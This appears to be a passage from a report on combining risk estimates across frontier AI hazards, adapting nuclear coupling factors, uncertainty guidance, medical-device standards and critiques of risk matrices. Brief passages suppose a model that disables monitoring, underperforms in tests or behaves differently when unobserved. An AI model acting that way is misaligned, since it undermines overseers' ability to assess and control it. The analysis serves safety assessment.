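The value of 0.2 came from comparing groups of two components with groups of four, as if the equivalent components at both reactors belonged to one group. This method gave a factor of 0.13 for emergency generators that fail to start and 0.23 for the circuit breakers in the worked example, so 0.2 was slightly too low for the breakers. But the team chose 0.05 for the breakers when it tried another approach based on expert judgement. Using 0.23 would raise the result from 0.173 to about 0.198 per million years, while using 0.05 would lower it to about 0.045.

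The service water pumps show why experts can disagree. Each reactor has six, and a fault that has disabled all six at one reactor may be widespread enough to reach the six at the other. But staff usually maintain the two reactors at different times, and most of the pumps run continuously, so someone might notice a fault before it spreads. The main analysis used a factor of 1.0, while the expert-judgement approach gave 0.1. The difference matters because loss of service water accounts for a quarter of the estimated damage to both reactors.

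More detailed work did not always change the estimates much. When the analysts examined weather-related power losses more closely, their estimate of how often both reactors would be damaged fell only from 0.447 to 0.435 times per million years. This small change supports the simplified method for these events, but it does not test the value of 0.2.

A high coupling factor is cautious only for estimating how often both reactors are damaged. Because it increases the overlap, it lowers the estimated frequency of damage to at least one reactor. At this site the effect is small, because assuming no overlap could raise the estimate only from 237 to 250. In the four-hazard example, the same kind of assumption lowers the total from 0.28% to 0.19%, which changes the result from a fail to a pass. A developer that compares the probability of at least one catastrophe with its tolerance should therefore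 assume no overlap unless it has evidence of overlap. When it estimates the chance of several catastrophes occurring together, it should assume strong coupling.

### A similar search across AI hazards

The eight kinds of dependency in the nuclear search can be adapted to a frontier model. The AI entries below are illustrations:

| Kind of dependency | At the two-reactor site | Possible AI counterpart |
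|---|---|---|
| Event that reaches several units | Earthquake | Theft of the model's files, which removes the filters for every hazard |
| Shared resource | Emergency water | The few staff who investigate alerts |
| Shared or connected system | Portable pumps | One logging system or one setting that controls several safeguards |
| Identical components | Breakers and generators | Biological and cyber filters built from the same underlying model |
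| Closeness | Equipment in connected buildings | Safeguards that run on the same computers |
| People and organisation | Common training and procedures | The same managers and release deadline for every safety case |
| Spread from one unit to another | Certain fires | A model that disables monitoring needed against human attackers |
| Similar response to one hazard | Structures that fail in the same earthquake | A jump in general ability that raises several risks at once |

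The nuclear categories mainly cover physical equipment and the people who operate it, so an AI developer would need to add the assumptions that its safety cases share. Several cases might assume, for example, that the model shows its full ability in tests, that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, or that outside attackers are no more skilled than the company's own testers. For each assumption, the developer would record which safety cases depend on it and how their risk estimates would change if it were false.

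A developer could measure some AI coupling factors directly. Suppose its testers find 50 ways around the biological filter, and 10 of them also defeat the cyber filter. The coupling factor from biological to cyber is 10 out of 50, or 0.2. If the testers know of 20 ways around the cyber filter, including those 10, the factor from cyber to biological is 10 out of 20, or 0.5. The NRC's analysts could use one factor in both directions because the reactors are nearly identical, but AI hazards differ enough to need a separate factor for each direction.

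These factors would describe filter failures in a test, and a real attacker might prefer the methods that defeat both. The developer would also have to estimate how likely each failure is to end in catastrophe, which the test does not measure.

The number of combinations is another obstacle. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues warn that their method may become impractical with more than two reactors, and four AI hazards have six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four. But the researchers also found the list of dependencies useful in itself. An AI developer who saw from such a list that three safety cases rely on the same logging system could install a second, independent one before estimating a coupling factor.

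## Adding estimates of unequal quality

The four-hazard example reaches its 0.28% total by adding four estimates as if they were equally good. In practice, one team may have extensive test results while another has little more than a cautious guess. One team may report a best estimate, which is meant to be realistic, and another a bounding estimate, which is set high so that the true risk lies below it.

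### A cautious figure among realistic ones

If the loss-of-control team can't produce a realistic estimate, it might report a bounding estimate of 0.31% instead of 0.09%:

| Hazard | Best estimates | Share of total | One bounding estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.08% | 29% | 0.08% | 16% |
| Cyberattack | 0.06% | 21% | 0.06% | 12% |
| Loss of control | 0.09% | 32% | 0.31% | 62% |
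| Manipulation | 0.05% | 18% | 0.05% | 10% |
| **Total** | **0.28%** | | **0.50%** | |

The 0.50% is a sound upper limit on the total if the other three figures are right, but it is a poor guide to which hazards contribute most. Loss of control seems almost four times as important as biological weapons, when the two risks are about equal. Halving the biological risk would remove 14% of the realistic total but only 8% of the inflated one, so the developer might decide the reduction isn't worth the money.

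Pessimism can also hide the risk added by removing a safeguard. If the loss-of-control team assumes that monitoring never works, its estimate is the same whether monitoring is on or off, and a proposal to switch it off appears to add no risk. The IAEA warns that a pessimistic assessment of a nuclear plant can make the risk added by a change look smaller than it is.

Estimates of fire risk at nuclear plants are often pessimistic. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855), written for the NRC. Tracing every cable through a plant takes a lot of work, so analysts sometimes assume that a fire would disable equipment that might actually survive and help cool the core. Simple fire models may also ignore attempts to put the fire out.

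The IAEA adds that analysts in a less mature field may choose pessimistic assumptions to make up for what they don't know. A hazard can therefore look large partly because nobody understands it well. But with AI, ignorance can also make an estimate too low. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because later users may draw out abilities that the tests missed.

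Drouin and colleagues still allow analysts to add estimates of unequal quality. They advise giving the decision-maker the result for each hazard as well as the total, and pointing out any estimate pessimistic enough to affect the decision. If a pessimistic estimate pushes the total over a limit, the analyst may be able to replace it with a more realistic one.

They describe three options for a hazard with no estimate. The plant's owner can extend the risk model, limit the proposed change to what the risk model already covers, or use a bounding estimate to show that the missing hazard doesn't matter. An AI developer could similarly limit its proposal by releasing the AI model only to vetted users until it has assessed the missing hazard.

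A bounding estimate is most useful when the total is still within the tolerance, because the developer doesn't need to refine it. When the total exceeds the tolerance, the developer can't tell whether the model is too risky or the estimate is too pessimistic. In the table, a realistic estimate would reduce the total from 0.50% to 0.28%, which still exceeds the 0.2% tolerance, but the developer would need to do the extra analysis to learn this.

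### Combining ranges with single figures

Some teams can give a range of possible risks and say how likely each part of it is, while others can give only one number. The IAEA combines the two kinds of result in these steps:

1. **Step 1.** Analysts calculate the total risk within each separate model, with a probability distribution where they can.
2. **Step 2A.** They combine the distributions, for example by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value from each distribution, adds the values up, and repeats this thousands of times to find out how often each total occurs.
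3. **Step 2B.** They add the single figures, which moves the whole combined distribution upwards without changing its width.
4. **Step 3.** They interpret the result and record how realistic each part is and how well it covers uncertainty.

In an invented case, the simulation for biological weapons and cyberattack gives a combined risk with a mean of 0.14% and a 90% chance of being between 0.05% and 0.30%. The other two teams supply one figure each, 0.09% and 0.05%. Adding these raises the mean to 0.28% and the range to 0.19% to 0.44%.

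Before this step, the top of the range was six times the bottom, and afterwards it is only 2.3 times. The total looks more precise even though the developer has added the two hazards whose uncertainty it could not describe. A reader who saw only the final range would probably trust it too much.

The IAEA notes that Step 2B gives a correct result only if the single figures are means. It expects most figures that are not means to be bounding estimates, which distort the total little if they are small compared with the rest of it. If one is large, the analyst should reconsider whether it belongs in the total. Inventing a distribution for it would not help, because the choice of distribution also needs a technical basis.

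US nuclear regulators faced this problem in the 1990s, when plant owners examined their reactors for weaknesses. Some owners modelled earthquakes in detail but used rougher screening methods for fires, and analysts then compared the results with those for internal events. According to the IAEA, simplifications could make the resulting numbers only general indicators of risk. A total for an AI model that mixes measured and guessed inputs is probably no better than a general indicator either.

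### Means add, but medians and percentiles do not

A team that describes its uncertainty with a distribution still has to choose which figure to report. Besides the mean, it could report the median, which the true risk is equally likely to be above or below, or the 95th percentile, which the true risk has a 5% chance of exceeding.

For a simple illustration, take four hazards that each have an 80% chance of carrying a yearly risk of 0.02% and a 20% chance of carrying a risk of 0.5%:

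| Figure reported | One hazard | Sum of four such figures | Correct figure for the total, if errors are independent | Correct figure for the total, if errors are fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.56% | 0.08% |
| Mean | 0.116% | 0.464% | 0.464% | 0.464% |
| 95th percentile | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.04% | 2.0% |

When the errors are independent, adding the medians makes the total far too low. Each hazard is probably at its lower value, but there is a 59% chance that at least one of the four is at the higher value. Adding the 95th percentiles makes the total too high, because all four hazards are at the higher value in only 0.16% of cases. The means add up correctly in both columns.

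Nuclear analysts often describe an uncertain frequency with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. Such a distribution has a long upper tail, so its mean is above its median. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, then:

σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 2.66 × median

If the figures in the four-hazard example are medians of this kind, the mean risks are 0.213% for biological weapons, 0.160% for cyberattack, 0.240% for loss of control and 0.133% for manipulation. The total is about 0.75% instead of 0.28%. All four hazards now exceed the per-hazard threshold of 0.1%, although neither the model nor the evidence has changed. A developer needs to state whether its threshold applies to the median or the mean.

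The NRC generally compares means with its guidelines. Drouin and colleagues report that the mean in a typical nuclear assessment is at about the 70th to 80th percentile. In this example it is at the 76th, so the true risk is more likely than not to be below the mean. The mean is higher than the median because it includes the small chance that the risk is many times larger. That chance matters a great deal when the harm is a catastrophe.

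The weakness of the mean is that it depends heavily on the upper tail, the part of the distribution analysts usually know least about. With the same medians, the means would total 0.45% if each 95th percentile were five times the median, and 1.47% if it were twenty times, so two teams could agree on the most likely range and still report very different means.

### One uncertain input in several estimates

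Several estimates may depend on the same uncertain number. For example, the biological and cyber teams might both need to estimate how many capable groups will try to misuse the model in a year. If more groups try than the teams assumed, both risks are higher than estimated.

Suppose this number is equally likely to make both risks half or one and a half times the teams' figures. The biological risk is then 0.04% or 0.12%, and the cyber risk is 0.03% or 0.09%. A simulation should draw the shared number once per run and use it for both hazards, which gives a combined risk of 0.07% half the time and 0.21% the other half. Drawing it separately for each hazard would give the same mean, 0.14%, but would produce 0.21% only a quarter of the time, which understates the chance of a high total.

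The IAEA points out that analysts lose this link if they add only the final distributions from separate models. It says the resulting error is usually not serious for nuclear plants. The error could be worse for AI if every hazard's estimate relies on the same capability tests.

When an analyst multiplies probabilities, a shared input changes the mean as well. Drouin and colleagues give the example of two valves side by side in a system that fails only if both fail to open. The estimated failure probability has a mean of 0.0015 and comes from the same data for both valves. Multiplying the two means gives 2.3 in a million. The correct mean is 6.0 in a million, 2.7 times as high, because if the true probability is higher than the estimate, it is higher for both valves. The variance, a measure of the spread, is about 50 times as high.

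Two AI safeguards built from the same underlying model could have the same problem. If each is equally likely to miss 1% or 19% of attacks, its average miss rate is 10%, and multiplying the two averages gives an estimate that 1% of attacks get past both. But if the two miss rates are always equal, the share getting past both is either 0.01% or 3.61%, which averages 1.81%.

This error can also lead analysts to discard scenarios. With a cut-off of 5 in a million, an analyst would drop the failure of both valves, estimated at 2.3 in a million, although its true mean is above the cut-off. Drouin and colleagues stress that this link between estimates is separate from a fault shared by the valves, and that a model needs to include both.

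### The chance that an argument is wrong

So far the uncertainty has concerned the numbers in a risk estimate, but the reasoning behind the estimate can be wrong too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

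A report might put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

For the four-hazard example, assume a 5% chance that each argument is unsound and a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe from that hazard if it is:

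| Hazard | Calculated risk × 95% | Added by doubt (5% × 2%) | Risk including doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.076% | 0.1% | 0.176% |
| Cyberattack | 0.057% | 0.1% | 0.157% |
| Loss of control | 0.0855% | 0.1% | 0.1855% |
| Manipulation | 0.0475% | 0.1% | 0.1475% |
| **Total** | **0.266%** | **0.4%** | **0.67%** |

Even if every calculated risk were zero, doubt about the arguments would still put the total at 0.4%, twice the overall tolerance, so this developer can't meet the tolerance by lowering its calculated risks. It would need stronger arguments, or safeguards that limit the harm when an argument turns out to be wrong.

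If each of the four arguments has a 95% chance of being sound and their flaws are independent, the chance that all four are sound is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If we don't know how the flaws are related, the chance could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. It is 95% if the only possible flaw is one that would make all four arguments unsound.

Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument's soundness by asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. If the probabilities of these are 99%, 97% and 99%, the whole argument has about a 95% chance of being sound. In a biological risk estimate, the theory might include the idea that test results predict real ability, and the model would be the list of routes from a user's request to an attack.

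They also look for evidence of how often such work goes wrong. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals, mostly from rounding and copying. Combining the work of several teams can introduce more errors. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software produced figures in imperial units and another team's software treated them as metric.

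These rates make it hard to assume that the chance of a serious flaw in an AI safety case is negligible. However, none of them measures the soundness of such a case, and a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion.

Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, the true risk has far more room to be higher than lower. They accept that, in general, doubt about an estimate could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. The correction for doubt matters much less for large risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

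A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt. If each hazard in the example had two independent arguments, each with a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both were unsound would be 0.25%. If one sound argument is enough to support the calculated risk, the total risk falls from 0.67% to about 0.30%. Two arguments that rely on the same capability tests would not reduce it this much, because one flaw in the tests could make both unsound.

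The developer also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. If the biological team has already raised its estimate to allow for unreliable tests, the 5% should cover only the other ways its argument could fail.

### A bound for the worst case

The 2% in this calculation is a judgement. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows what can be concluded without it. The work began with the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, in the early 1990s. The plant's software-based protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger reliability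 claim.

Bishop and colleagues recall that the reasoning at one stage seemed to be that people were fairly confident in the figure of 1 in 10,000, so they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. They asked when such a step is justified. If an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the probability of failure is below *y*, the expert's overall probability of failure can be no higher than:

*x* + *y* − *xy*

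This is Ord and colleagues' formula with the most pessimistic assumption, that failure is certain if the claim is false. Under that assumption, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true probability is below 1 in 10,000 to treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure.

In the four-hazard example, 95% confidence that the biological risk is below 0.08% gives a bound of about 5.1%. The four bounds add up to 20.3%, which is mathematically valid but of little use for a decision. To bring the biological bound down to the threshold of 0.1%, the team would need 99.98% confidence in that claim.

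Evidence of successful operation makes the method more practical. If an expert is initially 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 0.05% of demands, the upper bound on its probability of failure per demand is 1.05%. After 50 demands without a failure, the bound falls to 0.057%, and after 1,000 to 0.0504%. It can't fall below 0.05% unless the expert also gives some probability to an even better system. These figures assume that the demands represent real use and that the test detects every failure.

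This could help with parts of an AI safety case, such as a filter's performance on ordinary requests. It works less well against attackers, who look for unusual requests that a representative test would rarely include. It also helps little in estimating the yearly probability of catastrophe, where each demand is a year. Fifty demands would mean fifty years without a catastrophe, and the developer will have replaced the model long before then.

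### The doubts that remain

Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby take a broader approach in Assurance 2.0, a framework for building safety cases. Its users look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim or its evidence might be wrong, and try to resolve them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that someone must accept any unresolved defeaters before the case is complete.

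The framework also requires an explicit assessment of the risk from these residual doubts, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that this may be possible for some doubts but not all. For example, a developer may rely on monitoring after release to catch new kinds of attack, but it can't be sure that the monitoring would recognise them, and their novelty makes the risk difficult to quantify.

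Accepting doubts one at a time can create the same problem as accepting hazards one at a time. If a biological safety case has ten independent residual doubts, each with a 0.5% chance of making the argument unsound, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. A reviewer might reasonably dismiss each doubt as minor, even though their combined chance is nearly the 5% assumed in the earlier calculation.

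Goodenough and colleagues proposed recording confidence as the number of resolved doubts, or defeaters, out of the total, such as 18 out of 20. That score would be the same whether the two unresolved doubts were trivial or could each invalidate the whole case. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. They separately consider the strength of the supporting argument, the attempts to refute it and the residual doubts.

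### Whether guesses about confidence are worth using

An obvious objection is that all these confidence figures are guesses. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that experts struggle to give even one or two reliable points on a distribution and are especially poor at judging its extremes. The total is also sensitive to these figures. In the four-hazard example, it would be 0.30% if each argument had a 1% chance of being unsound and a 0.5% risk if it were, but 2.27% if those figures were 5% and 10%. A developer could therefore choose figures that give the answer it wants.

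Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering requires a number for uncertainty, even a guessed one, which the developer should update as it learns more. They expect an honest total to show that AI development is unacceptably dangerous, so they aren't neutral about the result, but their reply doesn't depend on that view. A developer that leaves doubt out of its total has in effect set it to zero, which is also a guess and almost certainly a worse one than 1% or 5%.

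This reply is more convincing as a reason to include doubt than as a reason to trust the resulting total. A developer can avoid relying on one guessed figure by working out how much doubt would change its decision. Four calculated risks of 0.04% add up to 0.16%, which is within the 0.2% tolerance. If the risk of catastrophe from a hazard is 2% when its argument is unsound, the total exceeds the tolerance once each argument has more than about a 0.5% chance of being unsound. If that risk is 10%, the limit is about 0.1%. Reviewers might disagree about whether the chance that an argument is unsound is 2% or 10%, but the total would exceed the tolerance either way.

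## Judging the overall risk without probabilities

AI developers mostly rate hazards in words such as "low" or "moderate", which they can't add up. Makers of medical devices have a similar problem, but an international standard requires them to judge the overall risk anyway.

### Overall residual risk in medical devices

ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires a device's manufacturer to consider each risk separately first, and either reduce it to an acceptable level or show that the benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer must then evaluate the whole device, "taking into account the contributions of all residual risks" (quoted in Outsourced Pharma, 2021). EU law has a similar two-part test for high-risk AI.

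Risks that are acceptable individually can still be unacceptable together. BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, an article from the British standards body, explains that several small risks can combine into an unexpectedly big one. For example, when one protective measure controls two risks, both could return if it fails. If the overall risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer must add safeguards, change the device or restrict its use, for instance by excluding vulnerable patients. If that isn't enough, the manufacturer must abandon the device.

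ISO (2019) lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable, but requires it to put its criteria and method of evaluation in the risk management plan. Anthropic's policy includes neither criteria nor a method for its overall assessment.

The 2019 edition also changed how manufacturers weigh benefits. Under the previous edition, a manufacturer first compared the overall risk with its criteria and considered the benefits only if the device did not meet those criteria. BSI explains that it was unclear which criteria applied and whether benefits could count in the first step. Manufacturers now evaluate the overall risk against the benefits in a single step.

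### What the guidance leaves to judgement

ISO/TR 24971 (ISO, 2020) is separate guidance on the standard, and the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it. The guidance rules out simply adding up the individual risks, for three reasons. The probabilities refer to different harms, which vary in severity. Some probabilities come from good data, while others are expert guesses or, as with software failures, can't be estimated. Broad severity categories also can't be combined.

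The first reason doesn't apply when several routes lead to the same harm. In that case, the guidance recommends combining the routes' probabilities, for example with a fault tree. An AI developer with a single definition of catastrophe could do the same if it had the probabilities.

For the rest, the guidance has no preferred method, but suggests several:

| Approach | What the manufacturer does | What it must still judge |
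|---|---|---|
| Weigh against benefits | Describes how large, likely and lasting the benefits are | How much benefit justifies the harm |
| Plot all the risks on one chart | Looks for many severe or likely risks, or a cluster just within the limits | How many borderline risks are too many |
| Compare with similar devices | Compares the risks one by one, using records of use and harm | Which devices are similar enough |
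| Consult experts | Asks people with clinical experience and some independence from the designers | Whose opinion should prevail |
| Investigate further | Examines borderline risks, and risks that share causes or safeguards | When it has investigated enough |

The guidance also covers safeguards that interfere with each other. One instruction might tell staff never to leave an unconscious patient unattended, while another tells them to stand behind a screen during X-rays. Each makes sense alone, but staff may be unable to follow both. Too many warnings can also make users pay less attention to each one. Four AI safety teams could create this problem by each sending more alerts to the same few reviewers.

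Some of these methods would work less well for AI. A new X-ray machine has predecessors with years of recorded use, but a frontier model has few comparable predecessors. Patients who are X-rayed receive both the benefit and much of the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm people who never used the model. Comparing a model with others also does little to show whether its risk is acceptable if the others are too dangerous.

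The guidance relies on expert judgement but sets conditions on it. The experts need suitable knowledge and authority, and the manufacturer should record why it accepted the overall risk. These conditions make the decision easier to challenge, although two competent panels could still disagree.

### Four rules applied to the same ratings

A developer that wants a more predictable verdict can use a fixed rule to combine its ratings. To test such rules, suppose that "low" means a yearly catastrophe risk below 0.01%, "moderate" means 0.01% to 0.1%, and "high" means more than 0.1%. The developer of these four invented models knows only the ratings, while the last column gives the true total:

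| Model | Biological | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | 0.095% |
| Q | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | 0.28% |
| R | High | Low | Low | Low | 0.165% |
| S | High | Low | Low | Low | 2.015% |

Model Q is the four-hazard example. R and S have the same ratings, but their biological risks are 0.15% and 2%. With an overall tolerance of 0.2%, a developer should accept P and R and reject Q and S. The rules give these verdicts:

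| Rule | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest rating decides, and "moderate" is acceptable | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Any "high" rating vetoes release | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Low = 1, moderate = 2, high = 3; accept a sum of up to 7 | Accept (5) | Reject (8) | Accept (6) | Accept (6) |
| Compensation: a replacement for Q may be worse in one place if it improves at least as much elsewhere | Accept | In use | Accept | Accept |

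Any rule that uses only the ratings will get at least one of the four wrong, because R and S have identical ratings.

### The highest rating and the veto

OpenAI's former scorecards used the first rule. It prevents many good results from offsetting one bad one, but it gives the same result for one moderate hazard as for ten. If each moderate hazard carried a 0.08% risk, the total risk would be 0.08% for one hazard and about 0.8% for ten.

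*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) uses a more detailed version of this rule. Assessors rate each scenario's severity from 1 to 6 and its likelihood from 0 to 8, and a table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The summary report gives the highest level for each group of the AI system's characteristics and a "total maximum risk level" for the whole assessment. The paper uses the maximum because averaging would give less weight to the most dangerous scenarios.

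Despite its name, the total maximum risk level is the level of the worst single scenario. For example, ten independent scenarios of equal severity, each with a 1 in 50 chance, would all fall below the top likelihood band, which covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 18%, which is well inside that band, but the reported maximum would be the same as for one scenario alone.

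Their method partly makes up for this with a second output, the Tallied Risk Matrix, which shows how many scenarios have each combination of severity and likelihood. A reader can see whether one scenario or ten reached the top level, but someone still has to decide what ten such scenarios mean for the overall risk, as with the chart in the medical guidance.

In the example, a veto gives the same verdicts as the highest-rating rule, but it only determines whether a model is blocked and doesn't rate the model as a whole. A developer can set a different veto level for each hazard, then use another method to judge the models that pass. Vetoes suit harms that the developer would not accept in exchange for any improvement elsewhere. In the example, though, the veto blocks R and allows Q, which is more dangerous.

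### Weighted sums and averages

A sum reflects the number of moderate hazards, so it correctly rules out Q. But the ratings "low", "moderate" and "high" only give an order, and scoring them 1, 2 and 3 adds information they don't contain. Scores of 1, 3 and 10 preserve the same order but give Q a total of 12 and R a total of 13, so R looks worse.

Weights can reverse the ranking too. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, Q looks worse than R if biological weapons get less than three times the weight of each other hazard, and R looks worse if they get more. A developer that knows the ratings before it chooses the weights can therefore choose weights that produce the result it wants.

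Multiplying such scores is just as doubtful. Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells risk management software, criticises an example in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety guidance. In that example, a "remote" event with "hazardous" consequences comes out as twice as risky as an "improbable" event with "major" ones, although the categories don't support that comparison.

Scores proportional to probability and harm would solve this, but the developer would then have to estimate both, which the ratings were meant to avoid.

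Another problem with an average is that adding low hazards lowers it. Model P averages 1.25. If its developer lists six more low hazards, the average falls to 1.1, even though the total risk has risen.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) combines two of these rules to rate AI agents that organisations build for their own use. The assessor scores twelve dimensions of risk from 1 to 3, averages those that apply, and also records the highest score. An agent with one score of 3 and eleven of 1 averages only 1.17, but the 3 is still on record. The two numbers would distinguish P, Q and R from one another, but not R from S.

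### Compensation

The compensation rule is a version of the "globally at least equivalent" principle in the survey by Ziosi and colleagues. Suppose a developer already uses Model Q and wants to replace it with Model R or Model S. Both are one step worse than Q for biological weapons and one step better for each of the other three hazards, so both pass the rule. But R would cut the total risk from 0.28% to 0.165%, while S would raise it to more than 2%.

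Compensation also compares a new model only with the existing one. Q already exceeds the tolerance, so a replacement with a total risk of 0.25% would be an improvement but still unacceptable. The rule therefore needs a separate limit on total risk.

The people who benefit from the reductions may not be those who face the increase. In the medical guidance's example, a manufacturer lets the risk to a device's user rise to reduce the risk to the patient. The guidance calls for extra care in such cases. The manufacturer can go through the major risks and explain why the trade is justified and why the combined risk is acceptable.

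### The rules in existing AI frameworks

*A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (Schmitz et al., 2024) examines how twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and research institutes combine different kinds of risk. The frameworks apply to AI systems in general and cover unfairness and poor data protection as well as threats to safety.

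Half of the frameworks explain how to put numbers on at least some risks, but fewer explain how to combine the numbers. Schmitz and colleagues found three kinds of numerical rule: taking the maximum, averaging, and adding some groups of scores while subtracting others. None of these rules uses weights that depend on the AI system's purpose. The frameworks that account for purpose give only general advice on combining risks, so assessors must work out the details themselves.

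A fixed rule makes assessments easy to carry out and compare, but it can't reflect that an unexplained answer matters more in stroke diagnosis than in estimating how long a car will take to charge. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend setting weights for each field of use. They acknowledge that general-purpose models are a problem for this approach, because nobody knows in advance what people will use them for. A developer of such a model can't take its weights from one field, and different fields might require conflicting weights.

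### Cox's results on risk matrices

The rules so far assume that the ratings are right. Many organisations produce ratings with a risk matrix, a table that turns a likelihood category and a severity category into one risk level. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of these tables and found several faults that also affect totals.

One problem with risk matrices is poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can also give very different risks the same rating, as with models R and S. Cox calls this range compression.

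A matrix can even give the smaller risk the higher rating. Suppose a matrix divides likelihood at 0.5% a year and severity at 5,000 deaths. A hazard is "low" if it is below both lines, "medium" if it is above one and "high" if it is above both:

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Deaths if it happens | Rating | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.65% | 1,000 | Medium | 6.5 |
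| Second | 0.1% | 6,500 | Medium | 6.5 |
| Third | 0.35% | 4,000 | Low | 14 |

The one low hazard has more expected harm than the two medium hazards together, but any reasonable rule for combining ratings would rank the two medium ones as worse.

In this example, the more severe hazards are less likely. Cox found that a risk matrix can then be "worse than useless", meaning that it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the result, notes that more severe hazards are quite commonly less likely. The same is plausible for AI, where the largest catastrophes may be the least likely.

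Cox also found that the categories can't guide spending effectively. In the ratings used for Models P to S, cutting one risk from 0.09% to 0.02% leaves it "moderate", while cutting another from 0.011% to 0.009% changes its rating to "low", even though the first cut removes 35 times as much risk.

Finally, different users may give opposite ratings to the same risks, because the categories require interpretation. This is a particular problem when separate teams rate separate hazards, since two ratings may differ only because the teams interpreted the categories differently.

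Some errors in risk matrices come from careless design. The Society of Petroleum Engineers reports that most of the oil-industry papers in one review used inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red ("unacceptable") cells represented less risk than some yellow ones. A consistent matrix avoids this mistake but still has limited resolution.

Experts disagree about what to do instead. Cox recommends using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing them with numerical ranges and probability distributions. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices can mislead but values them for organising a discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. His defence holds when people use a matrix to discuss which hazards to examine next, but it is much weaker when a developer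 uses the ratings to claim that the total risk is acceptable.

### Deaths, money and rights

Even perfect ratings of each hazard would leave the problem that deaths, economic losses and violations of people's rights have no agreed common unit.

One option is to keep separate totals. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a single figure for the whole system loses critical information about how different risks affect society. They therefore also group the results under six headings, including public health, the economy, critical infrastructure and the breakdown of governance. A government worried about its power grid can look at the results for critical infrastructure without first accepting somebody else's view of how blackouts compare with epidemics.

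Schmitz and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kaminski, who argues that violations of fundamental rights can't be quantified, and that adding up risks across society can lead to trade-offs that neglect harm to individuals. For example, if a model helps a government imprison its critics unlawfully, cheaper goods for everyone else don't compensate the prisoners.

However, a developer may be unable to avoid comparing harms when it makes a decision. Suppose it can release only one of two equally useful models:

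| Model | Expected deaths per year | Expected economic loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | $5 billion |
| Y | 30 | $1 billion |

A developer that chooses X accepts $4 billion in extra losses to avoid 20 deaths, which implies that avoiding one death is worth at least $200 million. Choosing Y implies that it is worth at most $200 million. The developer makes this comparison even if it never writes down a figure.

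Setting separate limits for deaths and economic damage doesn't remove the need to compare them. If the limits were 40 deaths and $6 billion, both models would pass and the developer would still have to choose between them. Whoever set the limits also had to decide how strict each should be. The severity scale that Wisakanto and colleagues use involves similar judgements. Each of its six levels covers deaths, economic damage and environmental damage, so placing a number of deaths and a sum of money at the same level treats them as roughly equal.

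A developer could instead treat some rights as absolute and refuse to release any model that would violate them. This rule is clear when a violation is certain, but a general-purpose model nearly always has some chance of contributing to one. A ban on any chance at all would rule out nearly every release, so the developer would need to decide how small a chance to tolerate, which again means weighing the right against the model's benefits.

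Separate totals are still useful because readers who value a death or a lost right differently from the developer can reach a different verdict from the same evidence. With only a combined score, they would have to accept the developer's values or redo the assessment.

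## Whether an integrated assessment can be made for frontier AI

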